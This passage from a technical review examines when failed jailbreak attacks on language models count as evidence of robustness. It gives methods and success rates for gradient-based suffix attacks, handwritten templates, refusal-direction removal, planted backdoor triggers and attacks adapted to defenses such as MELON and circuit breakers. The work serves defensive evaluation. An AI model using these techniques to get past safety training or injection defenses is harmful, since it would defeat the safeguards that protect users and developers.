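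To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built tasks on GPT-2 with solutions they had already found by brute force. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what the model wrote next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but a closing bracket is more likely if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". They kept pieces of text with few possible continuations and made the least likely one the target. Only about one sequence in a million produced it. The attacks could use 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the task, and any input that produced the target counted as a solution.

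The table gives the share of tasks each method solved, including runs with more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens available to the attack | GBDA | ARCA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 3.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 6.2% | 14.6% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% | 100% |

ARCA missed nearly nine solutions in ten, and GBDA missed almost all. With ten times as many tokens, GBDA still found just 9.5%, so its failure would raise a 50% prior that no solution exists to only 52.5%. For comparison, if one sequence in a million works, 256,000 random guesses, the number of candidates in a standard GCG run, would solve about 23% of the tasks.

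These results meant that the failed attacks on Vicuna couldn't be treated as evidence of robustness, but they didn't prove that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would break models like it. Later the same year, Zou and colleagues introduced such an attack, GCG, which got compliant replies from Vicuna on 99% of harmful requests.

### Planting a solution in the defended model

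Carlini and colleagues took the framework for their test from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, who had developed it for image classifiers. Brute force wasn't an option there, so Zimmermann and colleagues planted solutions instead. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
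2. Sample slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted range of changes and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a permitted input that the new classifier labels differently from the original image.
4. Run the defense's original attack on the new classifier and check whether it finds such an input.

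An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The attacks used in the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed. One of them succeeded on 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this failure to a bug that let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. When they fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on 100% of images. The repaired attack also reduced the defense's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

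Another defense used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its evaluators had used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that accounted for the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Nobody had shown that either defense was weak before, so the test was useful for predicting failures as well as explaining known ones.

An attack has to pass the test before its null results can be trusted, but passing is not sufficient. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one of them, the attack itself worked, but it moved images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the new classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. A low score is a reason to distrust an attack's null results but not its successes, since four of the improved attacks scored below 95% and still broke their defenses.

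*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) takes the less demanding approach of checking the attack's own optimization for signs of failure. It describes six ways gradient attacks go wrong. Such checks can reveal a broken attack, but they don't give a detection rate.

### Why restarts don't cure bias

A detection rate of 3.1% looks like something an evaluator could fix by repetition. One hundred independent tries would detect

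$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{100} = 95.7\%$$

of solutions, and if all of them failed, an even prior would rise to 95.9%. Restarts on one target are not independent tries, however, because they all use the same estimator on the same loss.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run solves a particular task. It varies between tasks, and its average is $d$. After $N$ restarts on each task, the detection rate is

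$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right] \le 1 - (1-d)^N.$$

The two sides are equal only if $p$ is the same for every task or $N = 1$. Otherwise the simple calculation overstates the detection rate, sometimes by a very large amount. In all three cases below, the average detection rate for a single run is 3.1%.

| How success varies between tasks | Detection rate, 10 restarts | Detection rate, 100 restarts | Belief after 100 failures, from 50% |
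|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 3.1% chance per run | 27.0% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 10% of tasks have a 31% chance, the rest none | 9.8% | 10.0% | 52.6% |
| 3.1% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50.8% |

Variance tends toward the first case, because an attack that fails from noisy gradient estimates draws new noise on the next run and may succeed. Bias tends toward the last case. In the earlier two-token example with the curved loss, a restart helps the straight-through estimator only if the better token starts with a probability above 1/3. With tens of thousands of tokens, an arbitrary start rarely gives the right token such a high probability.

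Restarts can help when poor starting points are the problem. SODA periodically clears its optimizer's memory and, at longer intervals, restarts from new random values. Without these resets, its exact recovery rate fell from 79.5% to 44.2%.

By contrast, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, report misses that repetition doesn't fix. They trained summarization models to write far too much when the prompt contained a secret trigger, then searched for the trigger by building up phrases that made the summaries longer. The search found the single-token trigger "seriously" in all ten copies of every model. When the trigger was "Briefly", which takes two tokens, the search recovered none of the 20 trigger tokens across ten separately trained copies of each of the four models.

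The search failed because of its objective. Many ordinary words, such as "extensively", also produce long summaries, and the search selected those instead. Once Li and colleagues added a penalty for inputs that resemble an explicit request for length, the search recovered between 14 and 19 of the 20 tokens. The gradient estimator played no part in this failure, but as with a biased estimator, rerunning the search unchanged would have kept returning the wrong words.

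An evaluator can measure how much restarts help by running several on each task with a known solution and counting the tasks that at least one restart solves. If the count stops growing after a few restarts, the remaining failures are probably systematic.

Attacking many different requests is usually more informative than restarting on one. With representative tests and a detection rate of 3.1%, attacks on 100 requests would all fail only 4.3% of the time if every request had a jailbreak, even if some were much harder to attack than others. They would all fail 73% of the time if only one request in ten had a jailbreak. A defense that distorts the gradient on every request would also make the attacks fail together.

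### Combining different attacks

The same reasoning applies to a set of different attacks. If two attacks have detection rates $d_1$ and $d_2$ and their misses are independent, their joint detection rate is

$$1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2).$$

For GBDA and ARCA on the GPT-2 tasks, this comes to 13.9%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 11.1% if GBDA solves only tasks that ARCA also solves, and 14.2% if they never solve the same task. At any of these rates, the failure of both attacks would raise an even prior to no more than 54%.

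The overlap matters much more for strong attacks. Two attacks that each detect 60% of jailbreaks could jointly detect anywhere from 60% to 100%, so the factor when both fail could be as low as 2.5 or, in principle, unlimited. To find the joint rate, the evaluator has to run both attacks on the same tasks with known solutions.

GCG and its close variants all choose candidates with the same token gradient, so they may all miss the same tokens. Adding a random search, or an attack that rewrites the whole request, should cover more of what they miss than adding another variant. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, six attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while two related attacks succeeded 90% and 94% of the time. Successful attacks often changed the form of the prompt or the pattern of the conversation. Some may fall outside a threat model limited to short suffixes, but a claim that the model resists jailbreaks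 in general has to cover them too.

### Rare tokens are not jailbreaks

One objection to the GPT-2 tests is that making a small model write an unusual token has little to do with making a chat model comply with a harmful request. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their targets aren't toxic and that both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for.

The reported figures show that ARCA's success rate depends on the task. On GPT-2, ARCA produced toxic words 84% of the time when its tokens came after the question, but solved only 11.1% of the known-solution tasks. The known-solution tasks must therefore have been harder than the toxic-word task on that model, and ARCA's detection rate for toxic words on Vicuna could have been well above 11.1%. The 52.9% in the first table is right only if the 11.1% rate also applies to toxic words on Vicuna. The tests still show that both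 attacks often miss solutions that exist.

Skapars and colleagues measured how strongly the rate depends on the task. They gave a small language model random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens, then had each attack try to reconstruct the input from the output. The attack was given either the model's scores for every possible next token or only 25 tokens of output text. The table shows how often each attack recovered the input exactly.

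| Attack | From the scores | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The ranking of the attacks changed as well as their success rates. PEZ does worse than GCG in every jailbreak comparison, but here it did slightly better when the scores were available. The relaxed attack SODA did far better than both discrete searches. Input length also had a large effect. SODA recovered 99.4% of four-token inputs from the scores but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs.

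Exact recovery is a stricter standard than an attacker needs. Many inputs can lead to the same text, but the second column counts only the original input as a success. So those percentages don't estimate how often the attacks would find a jailbreak. They do show that an attack's detection rate varies by task, and that a rate measured on one task may be off by a factor of ten or more on another.

*Claudini* uses a more recent task with a known solution, which is forcing a model to output a random string. This task is closer to jailbreaking because it applies the token-forcing loss to modern chat models.

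### Transfer to hardened models

A test on GPT-2 may also be weak evidence of how well an attack works on a model trained to resist attacks, especially when the attack passes. Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chat model with safety training, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on the chat model. An attack that passes on GPT-2 could still fail on the chat model, because safety training may have made the gradient less useful without removing the jailbreaks.

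Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem by building each test on the defended model itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do something similar for language models in *CSO-LLM*. To set up a detector for hidden triggers, they copy the model under inspection and fine-tune some of the copies to give a chosen answer whenever the prompt contains the meaningless string "nb cf". They then choose the detector's settings by how well it finds this known trigger.

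Evaluators could adapt the method to jailbreaks. They would fine-tune a copy of the hardened model to comply when a request carries a secret suffix, then run the attack on the copy to see whether it finds that suffix or any other that works. The main risk is that fine-tuning undoes part of the hardening, which would make the copy easier to attack than the original. Running the attack on a second copy, fine-tuned for as long but without the secret suffix, would help detect this.

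### Easy to plant, easy to find

Solutions that are easy to plant may also be unusually easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues found this problem in the second flawed evaluation that passed their test. Random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time on that test, so passing it meant little. They recommend starting with the hardest version of a test and easing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time, then running a random search with about as many evaluations as the attack used. If the attack doesn't clearly beat the random search, its score on the test is not evidence that the attack is strong. An attack that would break the real defense can also fail a test that is too hard.

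In language models, the result depends heavily on the choice of trigger. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to sort questions into seven topics and planted two triggers, the rare token "mb" and the innocuous phrase "Tell me seriously". The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered from ten models, for two ways of poisoning the training data.

| Method | "mb" (of 10) | "Tell me seriously" (of 30) |
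|---|---|---|
| Discrete search with a penalty for words typical of the target topic | 10 and 10 | 25 and 30 |
| The same search without the penalty | 10 and 10 | 5 and 8 |
| UAT, which picks tokens by first-order gradient predictions | 9 and 3 | 8 and 0 |
| DBS, a relaxed attack | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| GBDA | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

An evaluator who had tested the search without the penalty only on the single token "mb" would have put its detection rate at 100%, but it recovered only about a fifth of the tokens in the phrase. GBDA missed even "mb", which a scan of the roughly 58,000 English tokens in the vocabulary finds every time. The comparison puts the relaxed attacks at a disadvantage, though. On a smaller model, GBDA ran for 20 minutes and the discrete search for 1,400 minutes, and only finding the planted trigger counted as a success, even if other inputs had the same effect.

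That distinction was decisive in a 2023 competition on finding hidden triggers, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organizers had trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They gave the contestants every target string and the triggers for 20 of them. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the model's output on a contestant's input matched the target. PEZ scored 0.052, GBDA 0.056, GCG with its published code 0.068, ARCA 0.358, and the winning team's version of GCG 0.987.

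The winning inputs produced the targets almost perfectly, but they weren't the planted triggers. Their similarity to the real triggers was 0.167, about what random sentences of the same kind would score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that existing methods may be unsuitable for reliable audits. This is right for audits that must identify the planted trigger. But any input that produces the target is enough to refute a claim of robustness, and by that standard the winning attack did very well.

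The gap between 0.068 and 0.987 for two versions of GCG also means that a detection rate applies to a particular configuration, not to a named method. Part of the difference in the competition came from starting points. One team found that the search for one target's trigger converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for another target, even when the two had nothing visible in common. An evaluator looking for a first jailbreak has no known triggers to start from.

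Planted triggers also tend to be short and to work the same way every time. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research program that ran many rounds of trigger detection, says that searching for the trigger worked acceptably in more than half of the rounds. It warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers share a target or the trigger looks like ordinary data. Natural jailbreaks may well have those properties, so a test should include planted solutions of several lengths and kinds and report a separate detection rate for each.

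Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the attack solves every task. If an attack solves 10 tasks out of 10, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% (the lower limit at 95% confidence), and a null result would then change the odds by a factor of only 3.9. To support a detection rate of at least 95%, and so a factor of at least 20, the attack would have to solve 59 out of 59 independent tasks.

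## Causes of failure other than the gradient estimator

On Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, Soft-GCG did worse as the models got larger. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports success rates of 57.7% on the 1-billion-parameter model, 33.6% on the 4-billion and 0% on the 12-billion. The paper suggests that larger models may spread their representation of refusal over more of the network, which would make refusal harder to suppress.

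Ben-Tov and Sharif got harmful replies from Gemma 3 12B without optimization. They put each request into a handwritten prompt template from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), with meaningless filler where an optimized suffix would go. The replies scored 72% on average on StrongReject, a classifier that grades how harmful a reply is. With the same filler but no template, the average was 2%.

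The template rewrites the whole prompt, so it doesn't contradict the 0% result for 20-token suffixes. But it rules out the broader conclusion that Gemma 3 12B is hard to jailbreak.

### Possible explanations for the 0%

Soft-GCG's gradients are biased, and its mixtures can lose their effect when they are converted to tokens. But the same estimator had some success on the smaller models. The paper also doesn't report the losses on Gemma 3 12B before and after conversion, and those would help show where the attack failed.

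The paper lists vocabulary size as a confounder that it couldn't isolate. Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens, so Soft-GCG has to adjust 5.2 million scores for a 20-token suffix, compared with 640,000 on Llama 2. The larger vocabulary shouldn't make committing to a good token take much longer. If all scores start equal, a token needs a lead of $\ln 262{,}000 \approx 12.5$ to reach a probability of 50%, compared with 10.4 on Llama 2. At Soft-GCG's learning rate of 0.1, the difference is about 21 steps. Finding a good token among eight times as many candidates may be the harder part. Still, all Gemma 3 models share this vocabulary, so its size alone can't explain why success fell from 57.7% to 0% within the family.

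Limited compute is a more likely factor. Soft-GCG ran for 500 steps on the Gemma models, although 2,000 steps had given more consistent results on Llama 2. The paper therefore limits its conclusion about larger models to the compute available.

A 20-token suffix may also be too short, but there is little evidence on suffix length. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removed tokens from GCG suffixes of 20 and 30 tokens and kept about the same success rate. The highest compression ratio for any model and version of GCG was 10.5%, though one suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18. Some tokens in those suffixes were therefore unnecessary, but a longer suffix might still help where 20 tokens failed, because a search may need spare tokens on the way to a solution.

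Soft-GCG also optimized each suffix for several requests at once, which is harder than finding a separate suffix for each. GCG suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them all on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. An evaluator who makes only a few suffixes may get weak ones.

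A software check by Ben-Tov and Sharif is a closer comparison. They ran GCG on Gemma 3 12B for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes, one request at a time, and reached an average loss of 0.597. If this is an average per target token, as is usual, a ten-token target would have a probability of about 0.3%. GCG has no discretization gap, so the remaining loss is weak evidence that Soft-GCG's relaxation wasn't the only obstacle.

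### Targets and templates

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested whether the usual objective was limiting attacks on Gemma 3 12B. They used MAC, the version of GCG with momentum, as the search method throughout and changed one other part of the attack at a time. For each change, they optimized 45 suffixes, each for a single request, and scored them on 100 other requests. The table compares the median score for each change with that of the unchanged attack.

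| Change | Median score |
|---|---|
| Loss based on the target token's margin over the runner-up | Slightly lower |
| Extra term that draws the model's attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra term that pushes the model's internal state away from refusal | Slightly higher |
| Target taken from a jailbroken copy of the model | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search started from a handwritten jailbreak | More than twice as high, but much more variable |
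| Handwritten template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

Researchers make the jailbroken copy by removing a direction associated with refusal from the model's internal state. The copy then answers the harmful request, and the first 20 tokens of its answer become the target. This target is more natural for the model than a stock phrase, so a suffix that elicits it may be easier to find. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized each suffix for ten requests at once, the advantage over the standard target grew to about 2.9 times.

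The copy is also relevant to the idea that larger models represent refusal in a more distributed way. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* measured refusal directions only in Llama-2-7B-Chat. If removing a direction is enough to make Gemma 3 12B comply, its refusals still depend on something fairly simple inside the network, regardless of what makes them hard for Soft-GCG to overcome.

Optimizing the suffixes added little to the template's score, at most about 6 points in the single-request tests. An evaluator who reports a high success rate for a template plus a search should therefore also report the rate for the template alone, so that readers don't credit the search with the template's success.

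Improvements to the loss may not carry over to other models. On Gemma 2 2B and two other small models, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that increasing the model's attention to the suffix made suffixes work on more requests, up to five times as many. On Gemma 3 12B, the same idea gave a slightly lower median in the single-request tests, but about 1.5 times the standard median when each suffix was optimized for ten requests.

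### Optimizing for harmful replies

A target string is only one of many possible harmful replies, and a model can produce it and then back out. On Gemma 1.1 7B, one GCG suffix gave the target phrase a probability above 60%, yet the model went on to write a harmless reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* therefore drops the fixed target and maximizes the expected harmfulness of the reply:

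$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is a reply and $R(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. With $K$ sampled replies, the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j)\Big)\nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

The inner sum is a baseline, the average score of the other replies. If one of four replies is fully harmful and the others are harmless, the harmful reply gets a weight of 1 and the others each get $-1/3$. The attack then searches for tokens that make the harmful reply more likely and the harmless ones less likely.

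This is the REINFORCE estimator from the section on bias and variance, except that the random choice is the model's reply instead of a suffix token. If the replies are fair samples from the model, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of expected harmfulness with respect to the input vectors. It can still mispredict the effect of a full token swap, as GCG's usual gradient can.

In practice, the attack doesn't use fair samples either. A well-defended model almost never gives a harmful reply at the start of the search, so nearly all fair samples would score zero. The attack instead uses up to four selected replies: the usual agreement phrase, one random reply, the model's most likely reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random reply to the agreement phrase raised success only from 35% to 36%. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding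 the most likely reply raised it to 73%. The gain came from adapting the targets to the model and had little to do with lack of bias.

The next table gives success rates on 200 requests, with the search methods otherwise essentially unchanged.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected harmfulness | Projected gradient descent, fixed target | Projected gradient descent, expected harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
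| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

In the GCG results, the same HarmBench classifier guided the search and scored the final replies, so the search could have exploited the classifier's mistakes. For projected gradient descent, a different classifier guided the search, and success still rose on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2. Exploiting one classifier's mistakes therefore can't easily explain the whole improvement.

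A further test on Llama 3 8B compared how much the new objective and the gradient each helped. GCG with random swaps, selected by expected harmfulness, beat standard GCG by a large margin. With the same objective, real gradients did better than random swaps, but changing the objective helped more than using gradients. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* likewise reports that a better objective greatly improved GCG at forcing a model to output a given string.

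### Errors by the judge

Soft-GCG's results on Gemma 3 come from refusal-phrase matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of standard refusals. The success rate was 100% on the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, but the model had become incoherent. The decline in success rate with model size may therefore partly reflect how often the smaller models wrote nonsense.

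*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* also tested several other attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored the same replies three ways: by checking for refusal phrases, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, and with the HarmBench classifier.

| Attack | Success by refusal phrases | Success by Llama Guard | Success by HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
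| Suffix optimized against refusal in all layers | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

GCG never succeeded according to either classifier, although it looks like a strong attack when measured by phrase matching. Phrase matching also counted 39% of the replies to plain requests as successes, which shows how many harmless replies it lets through. Each classifier counted more than half of the replies as harmful once the refusal direction was removed, so the classifiers weren't simply rejecting everything. This GCG run was also weak by the standards of other papers, since it used 200 steps and one suffix for all requests.

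Missed successes, unlike false ones, can explain a success rate of 0%. Some of the models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* refused in their first sentences and then answered the request. Phrase matching would count such a reply as a refusal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was difficult because people labeled only replies that StrongReject had already flagged as harmful. The human labels agreed with StrongReject on 1,437 replies, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) The template's 72% score on Gemma 3 12B also comes from a StrongReject classifier, so it may be too high. But even if only 22% of that score were genuine, the template would still jailbreak the model regularly.

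These labels can't show how many jailbreaks the judges missed, and the strength of a null result depends on that number. Suppose a search finds a working suffix for 80% of vulnerable requests, and the judge misses a quarter of the compliant replies. Together they detect 60% of vulnerable requests, so a null result multiplies the odds of robustness by 2.5, instead of 5 with a perfect judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions. Some manipulations in that paper made judges label every harmful reply safe, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

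An evaluator can estimate the miss rate by reading a random sample of rejected replies. If a random sample of 300 contains no jailbreaks, the true share is probably below 1%, but 10,000 rejected replies could still include up to about 100 jailbreaks. Reading the replies with the lowest token-forcing loss or the highest judge scores is also worthwhile, since jailbreaks are more likely among them.

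Sampling too few replies per suffix can also make a working attack look like a failure. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that one sampled reply is too few to evaluate an input. If a suffix works 10% of the time, a test with one reply will miss it 90% of the time, and a test with 20 replies will miss it about 12% of the time. More replies also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one of 20 such replies about 18% of the time, so a person should check the apparent successes.

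### Defenses that block the search but not the jailbreaks

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial inputs in place. Researchers know it mainly from image classifiers, especially from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Some defenses passed each image through a step with no useful derivative, and others added randomness. They looked robust because standard attacks failed. Attackers then broke many of them by replacing the step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only, much as a straight-through estimator does, or by averaging the gradient over the randomness.

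Gradient masking makes the attacker's gradient estimate worse, so it partly overlaps with estimator bias. But the defense causes the error, so an attack that passed its tests on an undefended model may fail for a reason those tests couldn't detect.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that the organizers used a form of adversarial training to stop PEZ and GCG from easily finding the triggers hidden in a language model. This may be why both attacks did so badly in the competition, even though inputs that produced the targets existed.

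R2D2, the model trained against GCG suffixes, is a less certain case. GCG rarely succeeded on it, but Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% with random search and a handwritten template, with GPT-4 as the judge. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack is a classic sign of gradient masking. But the template may account for most of the attack's success, as it did on Gemma 3 12B, so a fair test would run GCG with the template too.

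Even without hiding gradients, a defense can look stronger than it is, because its developer may have trained or tuned it on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses by choosing an attack they expected to work against each one. Their methods included reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and gradients. The success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. For two defenses that use special prompting, it was as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, and an adapted search raised it to more than 95%. For Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan for malicious prompts, the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks.

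Attacks on MELON, a defense against instructions hidden in data, provide a rare measurement of how much an attack gains from adapting to a defense. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. A search without information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. When given a description of the defense, the search found inputs that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

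Human attackers did better still in Nasr and colleagues' competition, where more than 500 people collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The algorithm's failures, in nearly a third of cases, were therefore not evidence of robustness. The result doesn't show that a typical tester is better than the algorithm, because it compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

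Attacks on circuit breakers show how much a null result can depend on the choice of attack. On a protected Llama 3 8B, GCG with the standard loss succeeded on 2% of requests, which alone would make the defense look nearly perfect. GCG succeeded on 23% with the expected-harmfulness objective. The rate was 50% with targets taken from successful attacks on the unprotected model, but this covers only the requests for which GCG had broken that model. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench with reinforcement learning, which isn't limited to a 20-token suffix.

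### What an evaluation should report

A null result counts as evidence only if the evaluator has ruled out the other explanations for it. The table lists the measurements that would rule out most of these explanations and applies each measurement to Soft-GCG's failure on Gemma 3 12B.

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal | Application to Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Known-solution test | The attack misses jailbreaks that exist | Plant a secret suffix in a copy of the model and attack the copy |
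| Gradient-free baseline | The gradient is useless or misleading | Run random swaps with the same loss, suffix length and compute |
| Loss on real tokens | Conversion to text destroys the attack | Compare the loss of the final suffix with that of its mixture |
| Loss against budget | The search stopped too early | Record the best loss at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and beyond |
| Attack adapted to the defense | The attack is looking for the wrong thing | Take targets from a jailbroken copy, then try templates |

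The loss on real tokens also helps separate a weak search from a poor objective. If the loss stayed high, the search failed to optimize the objective. If it fell and the replies were still harmless, the target string was probably at fault. If people find harmful replies among those the judge rejected, the judge misclassified them. The success rate would be zero in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

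A loss curve that is still falling when the run ends means the budget was too small. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because an attack can stop finding improvements while the model still has many weaknesses. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, the beam searches reached a low loss quickly and then leveled off, while PAL, RAL and MAC went lower on the same models. An evaluator should therefore plot the loss curves of at least two different kinds of attack together.

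If the random-swap baseline does as well as the gradient attack, the gradient isn't helping on this model. If the baseline does better, gradient masking is likely. Both may also fail because they share a bad target string, so the evaluator should give both the best target available.

Adapting the attack is the hardest requirement to standardize, because it depends on the defense and on the evaluator's ingenuity. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since they often know best where the weaknesses are, and make it easy for others to try. Evaluators can at least report which attacks they designed for the defense, how much effort they spent, and what the attackers knew about the defense.

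### Why a cheap gradient attack is still worth running

A gradient attack can be useful even if its failure would be weak evidence of robustness, because its success shows that the defense is vulnerable. Against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized protective prompt, Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as their reinforcement-learning attack at 98%. An evaluator who had run the gradient attack first would have learned that RPO was vulnerable without running the reinforcement-learning attack.

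The costs favor trying. On Llama 2, a Soft-GCG run took about 2.5 minutes and a GCG run about 81. Suppose an evaluator wants one working jailbreak and turns to GCG only if Soft-GCG fails. If Soft-GCG succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time is

$$2.5 + (1-p) \times 81 \text{ minutes},$$

which is less than 81 minutes whenever $p$ exceeds 3.1%. The calculation assumes that someone checks the apparent successes properly. Even a failed run may not be wasted, since its suffix can serve as a starting point for GCG.

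An attack that needs little compute is also easy to repeat on every new version of a model, and a sudden success would show that an update had weakened the model. But developers may adjust a model until the attack stops working and then cite its failure as evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as targets for defenses. Developers who run such an attack during training should save a stronger one for the final evaluation.
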